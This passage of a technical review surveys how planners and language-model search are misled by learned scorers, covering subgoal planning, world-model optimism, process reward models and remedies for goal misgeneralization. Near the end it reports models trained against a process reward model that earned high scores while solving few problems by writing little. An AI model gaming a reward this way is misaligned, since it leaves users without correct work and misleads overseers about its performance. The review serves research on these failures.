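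They illustrate this with an artificial six-dimensional grid with ten positions along each dimension. The agent starts in one corner, the goal is in the opposite corner, and each step changes one coordinate by 1. A state's value is minus its distance to the goal, plus random noise with a spread of σ. The planner chooses among states at most k steps away. The candidates always include the one closest to the goal, and the others are random.

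Suppose the planner compares the best candidate with one that is no closer to the goal than the current state. The true difference in value is k, and the noise in the difference has a spread of σ√2. The best candidate therefore scores higher with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{k}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The table compares this probability with the share of tasks that the full search solved in Czechowski and colleagues' experiment, with a budget of 500 nodes:

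| Noise σ | Best candidate wins, k = 1 | Best candidate wins, k = 4 | Tasks solved, k = 1 | Tasks solved, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 83% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 61% | 14.2% | 100% |
| 20 | 51% | 56% | 0.6% | 98.3% |

With σ = 20, the advantage of subgoals in a single comparison is only five percentage points, but the planner also needs fewer comparisons. Crossing the grid takes more than 50 good choices in single steps and about 14 in moves of four steps. The planner can recover from a wrong choice, because best-first search can return to candidates it passed over. The grid favors subgoals, however, because a real generator does not always propose the best state within reach. In Sokoban, about 65% of the generated subgoals were closer to the solution than the state they started from, 17% were further away, and another 5% made the puzzle unsolvable.

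The value networks that Czechowski and colleagues trained show a similar pattern. Along solution paths for the inequality proofs, the estimated value fell between consecutive states 32% of the time, but between states four steps apart only 2% of the time. In Sokoban, one step towards the solution raised the value by 1.34 on average, while the values of nearby states at the same distance from the solution had a spread of 2.43. The probability that one of these equally distant states outscored the best immediate next state was 64%, compared with 29% for states four steps closer to the solution.

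Zawalski, Góral and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, added increasing random noise to the value estimates. The success rate of ordinary best-first search fell as low as 0%, while that of AdaSubS, which proposes subgoals at several distances, hardly changed. The spacing of the subgoals is probably only part of the reason, because the generator learned from solved examples and can guide the search towards a solution even when the values are poor. The advantage of subgoals disappeared when all the training examples came from a single source. Zawalski and colleagues found that examples from several solvers gave the value network inconsistent targets, and that subgoals helped the search skip over the resulting errors.

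### A proxy can grow with distance too

Spacing subgoals farther apart helps against random error because the true difference between two states grows with their distance, while the noise does not. A proxy's error can also grow with distance, so wider spacing may not help against it.

Suppose the value network has learned to score each state in a corridor by minus its distance to the wall, and the coin is in the other direction. The planner compares a state k steps nearer the coin with one k steps nearer the wall, which scores 2k higher before noise. With noise of σ = 3 on each score, the planner chooses the state nearer the wall 68% of the time if k = 1 and 97% of the time if k = 4. Spacing the states further apart therefore makes the noise less likely to send the agent toward the coin.

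If the proxy adds only a limited amount to the score, spacing subgoals farther apart can still help. Suppose the network adds 1 point for each step closer to the goal and 3 points for some irrelevant feature. A state with only the feature then scores higher than a state one step closer to the goal, but 1 point lower than a state four steps closer.

Subgoal Search has a further safeguard, because it continues until it finds a state that passes an exact test for a solution. If its value network had learned a proxy for the goal, it would waste its search budget but could not accept a wrong solution. A robot that must move before it has found a complete plan lacks this safeguard.

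### Ninety steps of optimization

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, measured what happens when a subgoal planner optimizes a plan for longer. They used the planner from *H-JEPA* (2026), which has several transition models, each predicting further ahead than the one below. The task was Visual AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must reach the place shown in a goal image. At each level, the planner starts from random action sequences and adjusts them for up to 90 steps to reduce the predicted distance to the current subgoal.

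At 720 points where the agent had to replan, Liu and colleagues stopped the optimization after 0, 10, 30 and 90 steps. They executed each plan from the same simulator state, usually for 10 moves, and compared the predicted squared distance to the subgoal with the real one. The real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, to about 6.7 after 90 steps, so the gap between the two, which Liu and colleagues call optimism, nearly doubled from 8.6 to 16.7.

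The fault behind this gap is in the predicted future. Both errors use the same distance formula and the same subgoal, and differ only in whether the final state is imagined or real. If C is the error and ε the optimism of a plan a, then

$$C_{\text{pred}}(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) - \varepsilon(a)$$

so the optimizer can lower the predicted error either by improving the plan or by finding actions about which the model is more optimistic. After the first few steps, it mostly did the second.

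This comparison cannot show whether the distance formula is itself a good score. Liu and colleagues could read the robot's position almost perfectly from the top-level code, but two places on opposite sides of a wall may have similar codes even if the robot must travel far to get from one to the other. Singh's two-room planner, described earlier, failed because of a distance score of this kind.

### The same model ranks other plans well

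The model's predictions were still useful for comparing plans that came from elsewhere. At 300 states, Liu and colleagues executed eight plans from each of three sources. One set came from eight separate optimizations, another was recorded actions from similar states in the training data, and the third came from a new network that proposes actions for the current state and subgoal.

| Source of the plans | Correlation of predicted and real ranking | Model picks the best of eight | Real error of the plan it picks | Average optimism |
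|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposal network | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Random guessing would pick the best plan 12.5% of the time, so the model could not tell the optimized plans apart. The plans may also have been hard to rank because their real quality was similar, but the high optimism shows that the model misjudged them badly. It ranked recorded actions best, although they led to poor results because they ignored the current subgoal.

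Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each use of the model requires. If the model overrates every plan by the same amount, their ranking does not change. An optimizer responds to how the error varies as the actions change, so it can exploit even small errors that vary sharply. Any search risks selecting overrated plans, but here the search also constructs the plans.

CriticJEPA therefore leaves the transition models unchanged and replaces most of the optimization. For each level, a proposal network learns from recorded trajectories to produce the actions between a starting state and a state the agent reached later. During planning, it proposes up to 200 action sequences, and the transition model selects the one with the lowest predicted error. In a second version, the planner first adjusts each proposal for five steps, with a penalty for moving far from the original.

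| Planner | Success on standard tasks | Success on new tasks | Computation per episode (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA | 67.6% | 74.7% | 131.0 |
| One proposal, no comparison | 44.7% | 45.3% | 0.25 |
| CriticJEPA, no adjustment | 78.7% | 87.3% | 1.62 |
| CriticJEPA, five steps | 89.1% | 92.0% | 5.11 |

Both the proposals and the comparison between them contribute to the result, since a single proposal does much worse than H-JEPA. In a test on one model with fixed numbers of proposals, the success rate was 84.0% with no optimization steps, 94.7% with two and 90.7% with twenty.

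The five-step version also beat H-JEPA in all the other domains, though by very different margins. In Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, success rose from 43.3% to 57.3% with two levels and from 9.3% to 22.7% with three. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, H-JEPA solved about half the episodes, while a single unadjusted proposal solved all of them, so using the transition model to evaluate proposals added nothing.

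The proposal network serves a similar purpose to MuZero's policy prior, and probably has the same weakness when a situation calls for behaviour missing from the recordings.

### Subgoals inside walls

Errors in the upper levels give the lower levels bad targets. Liu and colleagues ran H-JEPA three times on the same 50 maze tasks, changing only the random starting points of its searches. It solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the tasks in the three runs, but it solved 92% of them at least once. Changing only the top level's random starting points altered the outcome of 44% of the tasks.

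In the 24 tasks whose outcome varied, 14.3% of the top-level subgoals in failed runs decoded to maze positions within 0.8 metres of a wall, and 2.34% decoded to positions inside one. In successful runs, the figures were 7.1% and 0.89%. Across all 50 tasks, CriticJEPA without adjustment reduced the share of subgoals inside walls from 2.31% to 0.31%. The link between these subgoals and failure is a correlation, and most subgoals in failed runs were not near a wall, so impossible subgoals probably explain only some of the failures.

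In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they added a high-level planner to LeWorldModel, a small world model that normally plans over ordinary actions. On Push-T goals 50 steps away, success fell from 52.7% to 38.7%. When they replaced the planner's subgoals with real future states from recorded trajectories, the same low-level planner succeeded 73.3% of the time. The low-level planner could therefore reach good subgoals, but the high-level search was choosing bad ones.

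The high-level search found plans that scored well on its own criterion, which compared plans by their final predicted state. In a two-stage plan, that state closely matched the recorded one, with an error of 0.011. But the first predicted state, which the low-level planner had to aim for, had an error of 0.347, compared with 0.081 for the recorded macro-actions. The low success rate suggests that many of these plans were not good, though a plan can differ from the recording and still be good.

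Caselli and colleagues then restricted the search to small variations on macro-actions from the training data. Success on the 50-step goals rose to 48.7%, and to 64.0% when the agent also committed to its whole sequence of subgoals instead of choosing a new one at intervals. On goals 75 steps away, committing to the sequence lowered the success rate. The restricted planner did best there when it kept replanning, reaching 32.7%, compared with 18.0% for planning without subgoals. These results come from the best of many settings tried and are averaged over three random seeds.

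### Two kinds of impossible subgoal

The walls in AntMaze are one example of a wider problem that Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) studied in small grid worlds in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*. In one, the agent has to find a sword and a shield, avoid lava, and then defeat a monster for the only reward. It can never put down an item it has picked up.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two delusions, in which a planner wrongly estimates that it can reach an impossible subgoal and may then pursue it. In the first, the subgoal is a state that does not exist in the environment. For example, a generator might propose a state in which the agent stands on a square enclosed by lava. In the second, the subgoal is a real state that the agent cannot reach from its current state. Once the agent holds the sword, it cannot reach any state in which it doesn't have the sword, although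 such states were reachable earlier and may be again in another episode.

The planner scores a subgoal as the reward expected on the way plus the value of the subgoal. This score is misleading for an impossible subgoal, which should get only the value of the state where the agent actually ends up. If the generator invents a state next to the monster, the planner may give it a high value even if no path leads there.

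Their remedy is an additional network that estimates how many steps the agent will need to reach a given target. For each observed step from state s to state s′, training moves the estimate D according to

$$D(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s',g)$$

where g is the target. D is 0 if s′ is the target and infinite if the episode ends somewhere else. For a reachable target, the count eventually stops at an arrival. For an impossible one, it keeps growing. The network outputs a probability for each number of steps, so the planner can also ask how likely the agent is to arrive within a particular time, and reject targets for which the answer is too low.

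Whether a network learns to reject invented states as subgoals depends on its training data. The usual method takes a recorded step and treats another state from the same episode as if it had been the target. These targets never include invented states, so the network is never corrected for judging such states reachable. CoinRun's training levels had the same kind of gap, because none showed the end wall without a coin. Zhao and colleagues therefore took a quarter of the training targets from the planner's own generator, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and half from the usual method.

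### What rejecting subgoals achieved

Zhao and colleagues trained agents on 50 grids and tested them on new ones with more or less lava, using 20 random seeds. About 3% of the subgoals that Skipper's generator proposed did not exist, and about 5% were temporarily out of reach. The additional network's estimates were more accurate than Skipper's own for both kinds. With this network, Skipper chose impossible subgoals less often and succeeded more often on the new grids.

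LEAP is more vulnerable because it plans a single sequence of subgoals, and one impossible subgoal ruins the whole plan. It failed so often on the full-sized sword-and-shield grids that the experimenters switched to smaller ones. Rejecting subgoals helped it there, and helped more in a simpler environment without the sword and shield, where the only impossible states were invented ones.

The method also improved Dyna, an agent that plans in the background by learning from imagined steps. Dyna ignored an imagined step if the network gave it less than a 5% chance of being possible. Zhao and colleagues adapted the method to Dreamer as well, but lacked the computing power to obtain results.

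The grids were small enough to calculate which states were really reachable, so the measurements are unusually reliable, but the methods were not tested in larger environments. The new grids followed the same local rules as the training grids. Zhao (2025) says in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the methods will not apply when those rules change in unknown ways.

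### Reachable but wrong

Zhao and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as a delusional behaviour in which an agent competently pursues a problematic target. Zhao explains the connection in more detail in the later thesis, noting that the work did not start from that framework. The thesis treats Langosco and colleagues' distinction between capability failures and goal misgeneralization as separate questions about how competently the agent reaches its targets and whether those targets are valid. On this account, rejecting impossible subgoals reduces goal misgeneralization because the agent is less likely to favour an invalid target. It also reduces capability failures, because judging whether a target is reachable requires knowing what the agent can do.

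This uses "goal" more broadly than the definitions given earlier. An agent that heads for an invented state beside the monster still seems to pursue the reward for defeating the monster, but it is wrong about how to get there. That error is closer to KataGo's misjudgment of its encircled groups than to the behavior of an agent that runs past the coin. The classification would change if the agent kept seeking the invented state even when a reachable route to the monster scored just as well.

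A feasibility estimate also cannot detect a wrong goal that the agent can reach. The agent in the corridor can walk to the wall, so the estimator would rate the wall a feasible subgoal. If the value network assigns the wall a higher value than the coin, rejecting impossible subgoals may help the agent reach the wall, for the same reason that a better transition model did. Zhao and colleagues' experiments could not reveal this problem, because defeating the monster or reaching the marked goal earned the reward in every training and test grid.

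## Language models searched with learned step scorers

When a planner searches over text, each next state is the text so far plus the next piece of writing, so it cannot aim for a state that does not exist, as a subgoal planner can. Researchers use this kind of search to get better answers from large language models, programs that write text by sampling one likely continuation after another. A learned scorer decides which unfinished solutions the model should continue. In several experiments, wider search with such a scorer gave worse answers, sometimes worse than no search.

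### Search over written steps

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up. A state is a partial solution, an action is the next reasoning step, such as a line of algebra, and taking the action adds that step to the text. Because this transition is exact, a bad choice must come from the scorer, the search procedure, or the language model that proposes the steps, rather than from an error in the predicted future.

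Beam search is a simple way to search with a step scorer. If it keeps 8 partial solutions, the language model writes 8 possible next steps for each, the scorer rates all 64 results, and the search keeps the best 8 and repeats until the solutions are complete. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, an earlier survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes Monte Carlo tree search, which can return to branches it left and judges a branch by having the language model continue from it to an answer. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N complete solutions and the scorer picks one, so the scorer doesn't guide the writing.

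### What the scorers learn from

A process reward model predicts whether a step is correct, given the problem and the earlier steps. A value model predicts whether a partial solution will end in the right answer. The process reward model roughly corresponds to the reward predictor of the planners described so far, and the value model to their value network.

A process reward model needs a label for every step. In PRM800K, a dataset of solutions to competition mathematics problems, people labelled the steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that solutions in two standard tests average 7.1 and 13.4 steps, so this takes several times as much work as labelling final answers. The step labels in the Math-Shepherd dataset are instead estimated from sampled continuations, which makes them closer to value estimates. A value model needs only final answers. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided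 Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Yu, Li and Wang trained a value model on 50 sampled solutions to each school-level word problem in GSM8K and 100 to each competition problem in MATH.

Imbalanced step labels can bias a scorer toward accepting wrong steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. A scorer that marked every step correct would be right on nearly three quarters of them, and the paper finds that existing scorers accept too many wrong steps.

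### Correct steps that lead nowhere

A step can be correct without bringing the solution any closer. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* that a language model can get high correctness scores for steps that restate the problem or list its constraints.

More search can make this worse even if every score is accurate. Suppose 30% of the steps that a model proposes restate the problem and the rest attempt a calculation. A restatement is almost certainly correct and scores 0.99, while a calculation might contain a mistake and scores 0.9. With one candidate, the solution stalls 30% of the time. With five candidates, at least one is a restatement 83% of the time, and the search picks it. Similarly, the planner stayed at the instrumental state because waiting there always seemed worthwhile.

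Fadeeva and colleagues compared two scorers in beam search that kept five solutions and sampled five next steps for each. One predicted step correctness, and the other predicted the chance of reaching the right answer. The language model was Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion parameters, and both scorers came from the same 7-billion-parameter process reward model. The figures are the percentages of correct answers:

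| Problems | One sampled solution | Search with step-correctness scorer | Search with outcome scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 70.6 | 77.4 | 80.1 |
| OlympiadBench (harder mathematics) | 33.6 | 38.5 | 43.8 |
| ScienceQA | 56.0 | 44.8 | 64.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.1 | 31.1 | 49.9 |
| Logic puzzles | 44.2 | 38.0 | 55.0 |

The scorers had trained on material drawn from MATH. Outside mathematics, search with the step scorer did worse than a single answer without search, while search with the outcome scorer still helped, so unfamiliar problems alone cannot explain the step scorer's failure. Search with the step scorer also generated about 60% more text per problem than search with the outcome scorer. This is consistent with its solutions stalling, although the amount of text does not show what it contained. Another advantage for the outcome scorer was that its training labels came from continuations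 sampled for this set-up.

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) scores a step by how much it changes another model's chance of finishing correctly, so a step that only repeats earlier text should score low. Search with this scorer was over 8% more accurate than best-of-N sampling with an outcome scorer, but the two setups differed in both scorer and method, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

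### Length, order and confident wording

Researchers have also looked for learned proxies by editing solutions in ways that don't affect their correctness. *CoLD* (2025) reports that process reward models score a longer version of a step higher than a concise one with the same meaning. In *EST-PRM* (2026), Shihab, Afrin and colleagues tested five scorers on 4,687 solutions by adding redundant steps, reordering steps whose order did not matter, and inserting phrases such as "clearly". Padding raised the scores from Qwen's process reward model by more than 10% in 47.6% of cases. Math-Shepherd's scorer was the most sensitive to order, and reordering reduced the correlation between its scores and correctness from 0.38 to about 0.23.

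Results on padding conflict. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a solution or changing its verbosity moved the scores of Qwen's model and a model called Skywork by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. Different ways of combining step scores may explain part of the conflict. For Qwen's model, Tiwari and colleagues rated each solution by its lowest step score, which an extra step cannot raise unless it changes the scores of later steps. An extra step can raise an average, however. If four steps average 0.6, adding two restatements that score 0.95 raises the average to about 0.72. A 10% rise from a low score can also be smaller than 0.1.

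Tiwari and colleagues then paired solutions with the wrong questions. The score from Skywork's model usually fell by about 0.8, but the score from Qwen's mostly stayed high. They suggest that such scorers detect fluent reasoning and do not verify it. A difference in training could also explain this result. According to the paper, Qwen's model was trained to find the first wrong step and Skywork's to estimate the chance of success, and a solution to a different question may contain no wrong step. Their other test, in which they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, is harder to explain this way, because the score from Qwen's model fell sharply for some solutions but barely changed for many others.

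The scorers have different weaknesses, whereas the Go programs all misjudged rings. This suggests that each scorer's labels and training data determine which features raise its scores. It is unclear whether these features cause search to fail. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025), tree search guided by Qwen's model produced final solutions with fewer steps than best-of-N sampling did, so a simple preference for longer solutions does not explain the search's results.

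### When a larger search lowers accuracy

Yu and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter language models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. They compared beam search with independent sampling that produced the same number of complete solutions, and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. On GSM8K, beam search with a process reward model had coverage more than 20 points higher than sampling when each method produced one solution, but about 5 points lower when each produced 32. On MATH, its coverage was nearly 30 points lower at 32 solutions. Beam search solutions often share their early steps and so vary less, which probably explains part of the gap at 32.

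Trailing independent sampling is not the same as getting worse, but several studies also increased the budget of one search method:

| Study | Scorer | Change in budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Value model or process reward model | More candidate steps, with eight solutions kept | No gain, and in some cases lower coverage |
| Fadeeva and colleagues | Step correctness | From one to eight solutions, with as many candidates for each | Accuracy fell from about five on OlympiadBench and three on ScienceQA, but search remained competitive on MATH |
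| Cinquin and colleagues | Qwen's process reward model | From 6 to 20 candidates, with one solution kept | 71.6% to 71.2% |

More search can raise or lower accuracy depending on the scorer. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran the same beam search with two scorers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. When the scorer was the language model's own confidence in its text, going from one solution to four lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, and left Qwen unchanged. With the Math-Shepherd scorer, the same change raised accuracy by 6.2, 8.9 and 3.4 points respectively. The standard errors are large, and both falls are less than twice the combined error. The gains included subjects such as medicine and logic, so a scorer trained on mathematics does not always fail in other subjects.

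Wider search has also helped language-model agents that carry out tasks. According to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), scoring nine possible actions per step instead of taking a single proposed action raised agents' success rates by 7 points to 55.7% on TauBench and by 4.5 points to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench.

Dalal and colleagues attribute the harm to random scoring error. If correct steps are better than incorrect ones by Δ and the errors have a spread of σ, they estimate that search helps up to a pool of

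$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

candidates. A ratio Δ/σ of 1 allows about 3 candidates, and a ratio of 2.33 allows 16. They did not measure Δ or σ, so their results are consistent with the formula but do not test it.

The formula also assumes that only one candidate is correct, however large the pool, which they describe as the hardest case. When Δ = σ, a single correct candidate gets the highest score about 55% of the time in a pool of four and about 26% of the time in a pool of 16. But a language model that writes a correct step a quarter of the time will produce about four correct steps in 16 samples, and one of those gets the highest score about 67% of the time. So random error of equal size for every candidate explains a decline only when extra samples add hardly any correct steps. Otherwise, the errors must be larger for some kinds of step or depend on a feature that wrong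 steps share.

Tests on unfamiliar problems suggest that such errors matter. Yu and colleagues retrained the DeepSeekMath generator and its value model without MATH's hardest problems. On those problems, search with 32 solutions scored 32.8 points below independent sampling, compared with 23.9 points below when training included them. Cinquin and colleagues found that scores from Qwen's model correlated less with correctness on problem types outside its training data. Neither study identified a feature that the overrated solutions shared.

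### Replacing the learned scorer with a perfect one

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) tested how a scorer's accuracy affects planning. CodeLlama, a language model with 13 billion parameters, wrote database queries and short programs for GSM8K problems. A simulated scorer had access to the right results but gave the opposite score at random in a chosen share of cases. At 80% accuracy or below, tree search did worse than choosing among complete programs. At 90%, its results improved sharply and it began to beat the alternatives.

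The search needed such accuracy partly because it gave each step the highest score among the endings the language model wrote for that partial program. If five endings are all wrong, an 80% accurate scorer gives at least one of them a falsely high score 67% of the time, and a 90% accurate scorer does so 41% of the time. These errors were random, so the 90% threshold may not apply to a learned scorer, whose errors may concentrate on one kind of step.

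With the perfect scorer, tree search solved 29.3% of the problems in Bird, the harder set of database queries, so scoring errors cannot account for the remaining 71%. Sometimes every early step scored 0 until the language model happened to write a correct program.

Cinquin and colleagues also separated the scorer's errors from the generator's. On 23 sets of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math with 7 billion parameters wrote at least one correct answer in eight attempts for 79.8% of problems. Best-of-eight sampling with Qwen's process reward model got 72.7% right, and no tree search did better. Beam search got 71.9%. Always choosing a correct answer when there was one would have added about 7 points, but for 20% of problems none of the eight was correct. The scores were also less reliable early in a solution. Their correlation with correctness was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier.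 Unreliable early scores do more harm to methods that discard unfinished solutions than to methods that choose among finished ones.

Yu and colleagues attributed a larger share of failures to the scorer. They had the language model continue from candidate steps and counted a step as valid if any continuation reached the right answer. In 77–89% of the failures of value-guided search, the search had valid steps available at some stage and discarded all of them. They also compared the scorer's first selection with a perfect one. As the number of candidates grew, perfect selection found valid steps for more problems, while the learned scorer improved little or got worse.

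Their definition of a valid step probably overstates the scorer's share of the failures. On MATH they used 16 continuations and counted a step as valid if any of them succeeded, so a step from which the model succeeds only 5% of the time has a 56% chance of counting as valid. Keeping that step would solve the problem only if the later choices were also good.

### What the language model never writes

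As with MuZero, a modest search with a good scorer often helps and a larger one can hurt. The language model guides the search much as MuZero's policy prior does, but it limits the search more strictly. A long enough MuZero search tries even unlikely actions, whereas a step that the language model never samples is not in the tree, so even a perfect scorer cannot choose it. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) finds that language models often propose the same step in different words, such as "3+4=7" and "4+3=7", and that this repetition grows with the number of candidates.

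Search in Go eventually reaches positions where the rules decide the result. A written solution to a mathematics problem usually ends without such a check, so the learned scorer also judges the final answer, and searching further ahead does not necessarily correct its errors. In a 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues accordingly consider tree search most useful when the result can be tested reliably, for example by running a program against test cases.

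Whether these failures are goal misgeneralization depends on the scorer. A step-correctness scorer that rewards harmless restatements may be predicting its labels accurately. In that case the fault lies in using correctness to measure progress, which is closer to reward misspecification. A value model trained on final answers is a better candidate for goal misgeneralization, because its labels measure success. If it learned that long or confident solutions tend to be right, it could steer the search towards such solutions on new problems. Testing this would require checking whether the solutions that displace correct ones become longer or more confident as the budget grows.

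Training the language model itself to raise the score removes the limit on what it writes. Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) this way on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The trained models earned scores above 0.9 while getting fewer than 4% of the answers right. Those trained on Qwen's process reward model avoided errors by attempting little. Fadeeva and colleagues used the same scorer and also saw it reward steps that did not advance the solution. The best-supported account so far is therefore that this scorer overrates text with little in it to fault.

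## Remedies aimed at the data, the predictor and the planner

Researchers have tried to prevent these failures by changing an agent's training data, changing what its reward predictor learns from that data, and lowering the scores of plans whose outcomes are uncertain. Each remedy works better for some faults than others. For example, averaging several predictors removes much of the random scoring error but keeps any proxy they share.

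### Training on the levels with the highest regret

A proxy survives training if the levels that would expose it are rare. Suppose the coin is away from the wall in 1% of corridor levels. An agent that always walks to the wall still gets the coin in the other 99%, so correcting this behavior would only slightly increase the average reward that training maximizes.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes selecting levels by regret, which is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return that the agent gets there:

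$$\text{regret}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)$$

V(π, θ) is the expected discounted return of policy π in level θ. In corridor levels with the coin at the wall, the agent's regret is 0. In a level with the coin four steps away on the other side, it is 0.9³, or 0.73, because the best policy gets the coin and the agent gets nothing. During training, a second algorithm, called the adversary, searches for levels with high regret and gives them to the agent more often. An agent that ignores the coin therefore trains on more and more levels with a moved coin.

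Selecting the levels with the lowest return works much worse, because some levels are impossible. If no agent can reach the coin, both the return and the regret are 0. When the experimenters used an adversary that selected for low returns, it filled its collection with levels in which the agents earned nothing, and the agents then did badly even in ordinary levels.

The paper also proves that the two ways of training offer different protection when returns lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary training that gets within ε of the best average return can still produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly, if the levels that separate the proxy from the true goal make up a share α of the training levels that is no larger than ε. Such a policy loses at most 1 in each separating level, and so at most α on average. Training that gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret produces a policy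 that is within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels. The proof relies on the policy observing the whole level, so that one policy could be optimal in every level and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero.

The two results use the same ε, but keeping worst-case regret within ε is much harder than coming within ε of the best average return. A policy within 1% of the best average return can fail completely in 1% of levels, whereas a policy with a worst-case regret of 1% cannot fail badly in any. The theorem shows that achieving minimax regret rules out goal misgeneralization, but not that a training method will achieve it.

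The experimenters tested this in three grid mazes, varying the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The cheese was normally in a corner in one maze and on a dish in another. The third maze was a version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in separating ones. With domain randomization, agents pursued the proxy until separating levels made up about 10% of training in the corner maze and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in the dish maze. They kept collecting the proxy reward in the separating levels, which is evidence of a wrong goal rather than incompetence. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough to prevent most of the mistakes.

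Regret-based training needed fewer separating levels. In the corner maze, every version worked when they made up 1% of levels. The strongest version created new levels by editing those already in its collection and calculated the exact best possible return in each level. It was robust in all three mazes at every share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

Outside small grids, a designer can rarely calculate the best possible return in a level, so the experimenters also tried estimating it as the highest return the agent had achieved there. With this estimate, the adversary in Keys and Chests underestimated regret in the separating levels, because an agent seldom earns a high return by chance when chests are scarce, so the editing method did worse than domain randomization. Every regret-based method that relied on this estimate also failed once separating levels became rare enough. Editing helped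 even when the original training levels included no separating ones, but only if the edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese.

Training with regret took about twice as long in the two simpler mazes (80 minutes instead of 40), because the agent has to play extra levels to measure its regret. The method also assumes that the environment gives the correct reward in the unusual levels.

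All these agents were policies. A planner's regret would depend on its search as well as its evaluator, which could be useful. In the earlier example, levels with the coin within four steps of the start never corrected the value network's error about the wall, because the planner always found the coin. The planner would have zero regret in those levels, so an adversary would favour levels with more distant coins, where the planner fails. But the adversary would find only failures that occur at the search budget used in training. If only a larger search reaches an overrated state, as may have happened in MuZero's Minipacman mazes, regret would stay low until someone increased the budget.

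High regret in a level does not identify the fault either, since the evaluator may have learned a proxy, its scores may contain random errors, or the transition model may predict the wrong future. More experience of that level could help in each case.

### Several reward functions that fit the same data

Designers cannot always create levels that expose a proxy and give the correct reward in them. They can instead learn several reward functions that all fit the training data and ask a person to choose among them. The 2023 paper *CoinRun*, mainly from the company Aligned AI, tests this in the game with the moved coin.

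The agent first trained on 100,000 ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, where it saved images from the first 50 steps but received no information about reward. The company's algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two reward functions. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end, and the other rewarded getting the coin. A person could look at a high-scoring image for each and pick the right one, which is a single bit of feedback. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward. The test covered 50,000 new levels:

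| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Trained on the average of the two functions, no feedback | 65.4% |
| Trained on the function that the person chose | 71.7% |

The paper calls the last result a more than fourfold improvement on standard training, but that ratio compares how far each agent beat one that always moves right (16.2 points against 3.6). The share of coins collected rose by 12.6 points, and the best agent still missed 28% of the coins. Without a comparison with an agent trained on the true reward in these levels, it is unclear whether it missed them because of a wrong goal or a lack of skill. In one level, the agent turned back for a coin where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, which is some direct evidence that the goal changed.

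The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper does not explain how it finds the second reward function. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes a published method with a similar purpose. The method trains one model, then trains a second to fit the same data while making its predictions differ as much as possible from the first model's on data from the new conditions.

The corridor example shows why this can work. The original predictor assigns a reward of 0.8 to the wall without a coin and 0.2 to the coin without a wall. These two rewards also add up to 1 in every other predictor that fits the data. If neither can be negative, the predictor that differs most from the original assigns 0 to the wall and 1 to the coin, which is the intended reward. A person can then choose between the two predictors by saying whether the goal is the wall or the coin.

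Without that answer, a planner could average the two predictors, which gives 0.4 to the wall and 0.6 to the coin. With the wall nine steps away and the coin four, the coin scores 0.44 and the wall 0.17, so the planner goes to the coin. If the distances were swapped, the coin would score 0.26 and the wall at least 0.29, so the planner would go to the wall. This resembles the result in the table, where averaging helped but feedback helped more.

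The method targets learned proxies and does not correct errors in the transition model. It also needs observations from the new conditions, because the predictors need inputs on which they can disagree. Images contain many features, so the second model may disagree with the first over a feature unrelated to the goal. A planner would also need a new value network.

### A language model as the judge

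Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to provide feedback for an agent learning a maze game. The cheese always lay within a region in the upper right corner during training but could be anywhere in the tests. After two-thirds of the 75 million training steps, they gave GPT-4 records of the agent's attempts and asked how the training might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, the answer included the point that the cheese and its location could not be told apart as goals.

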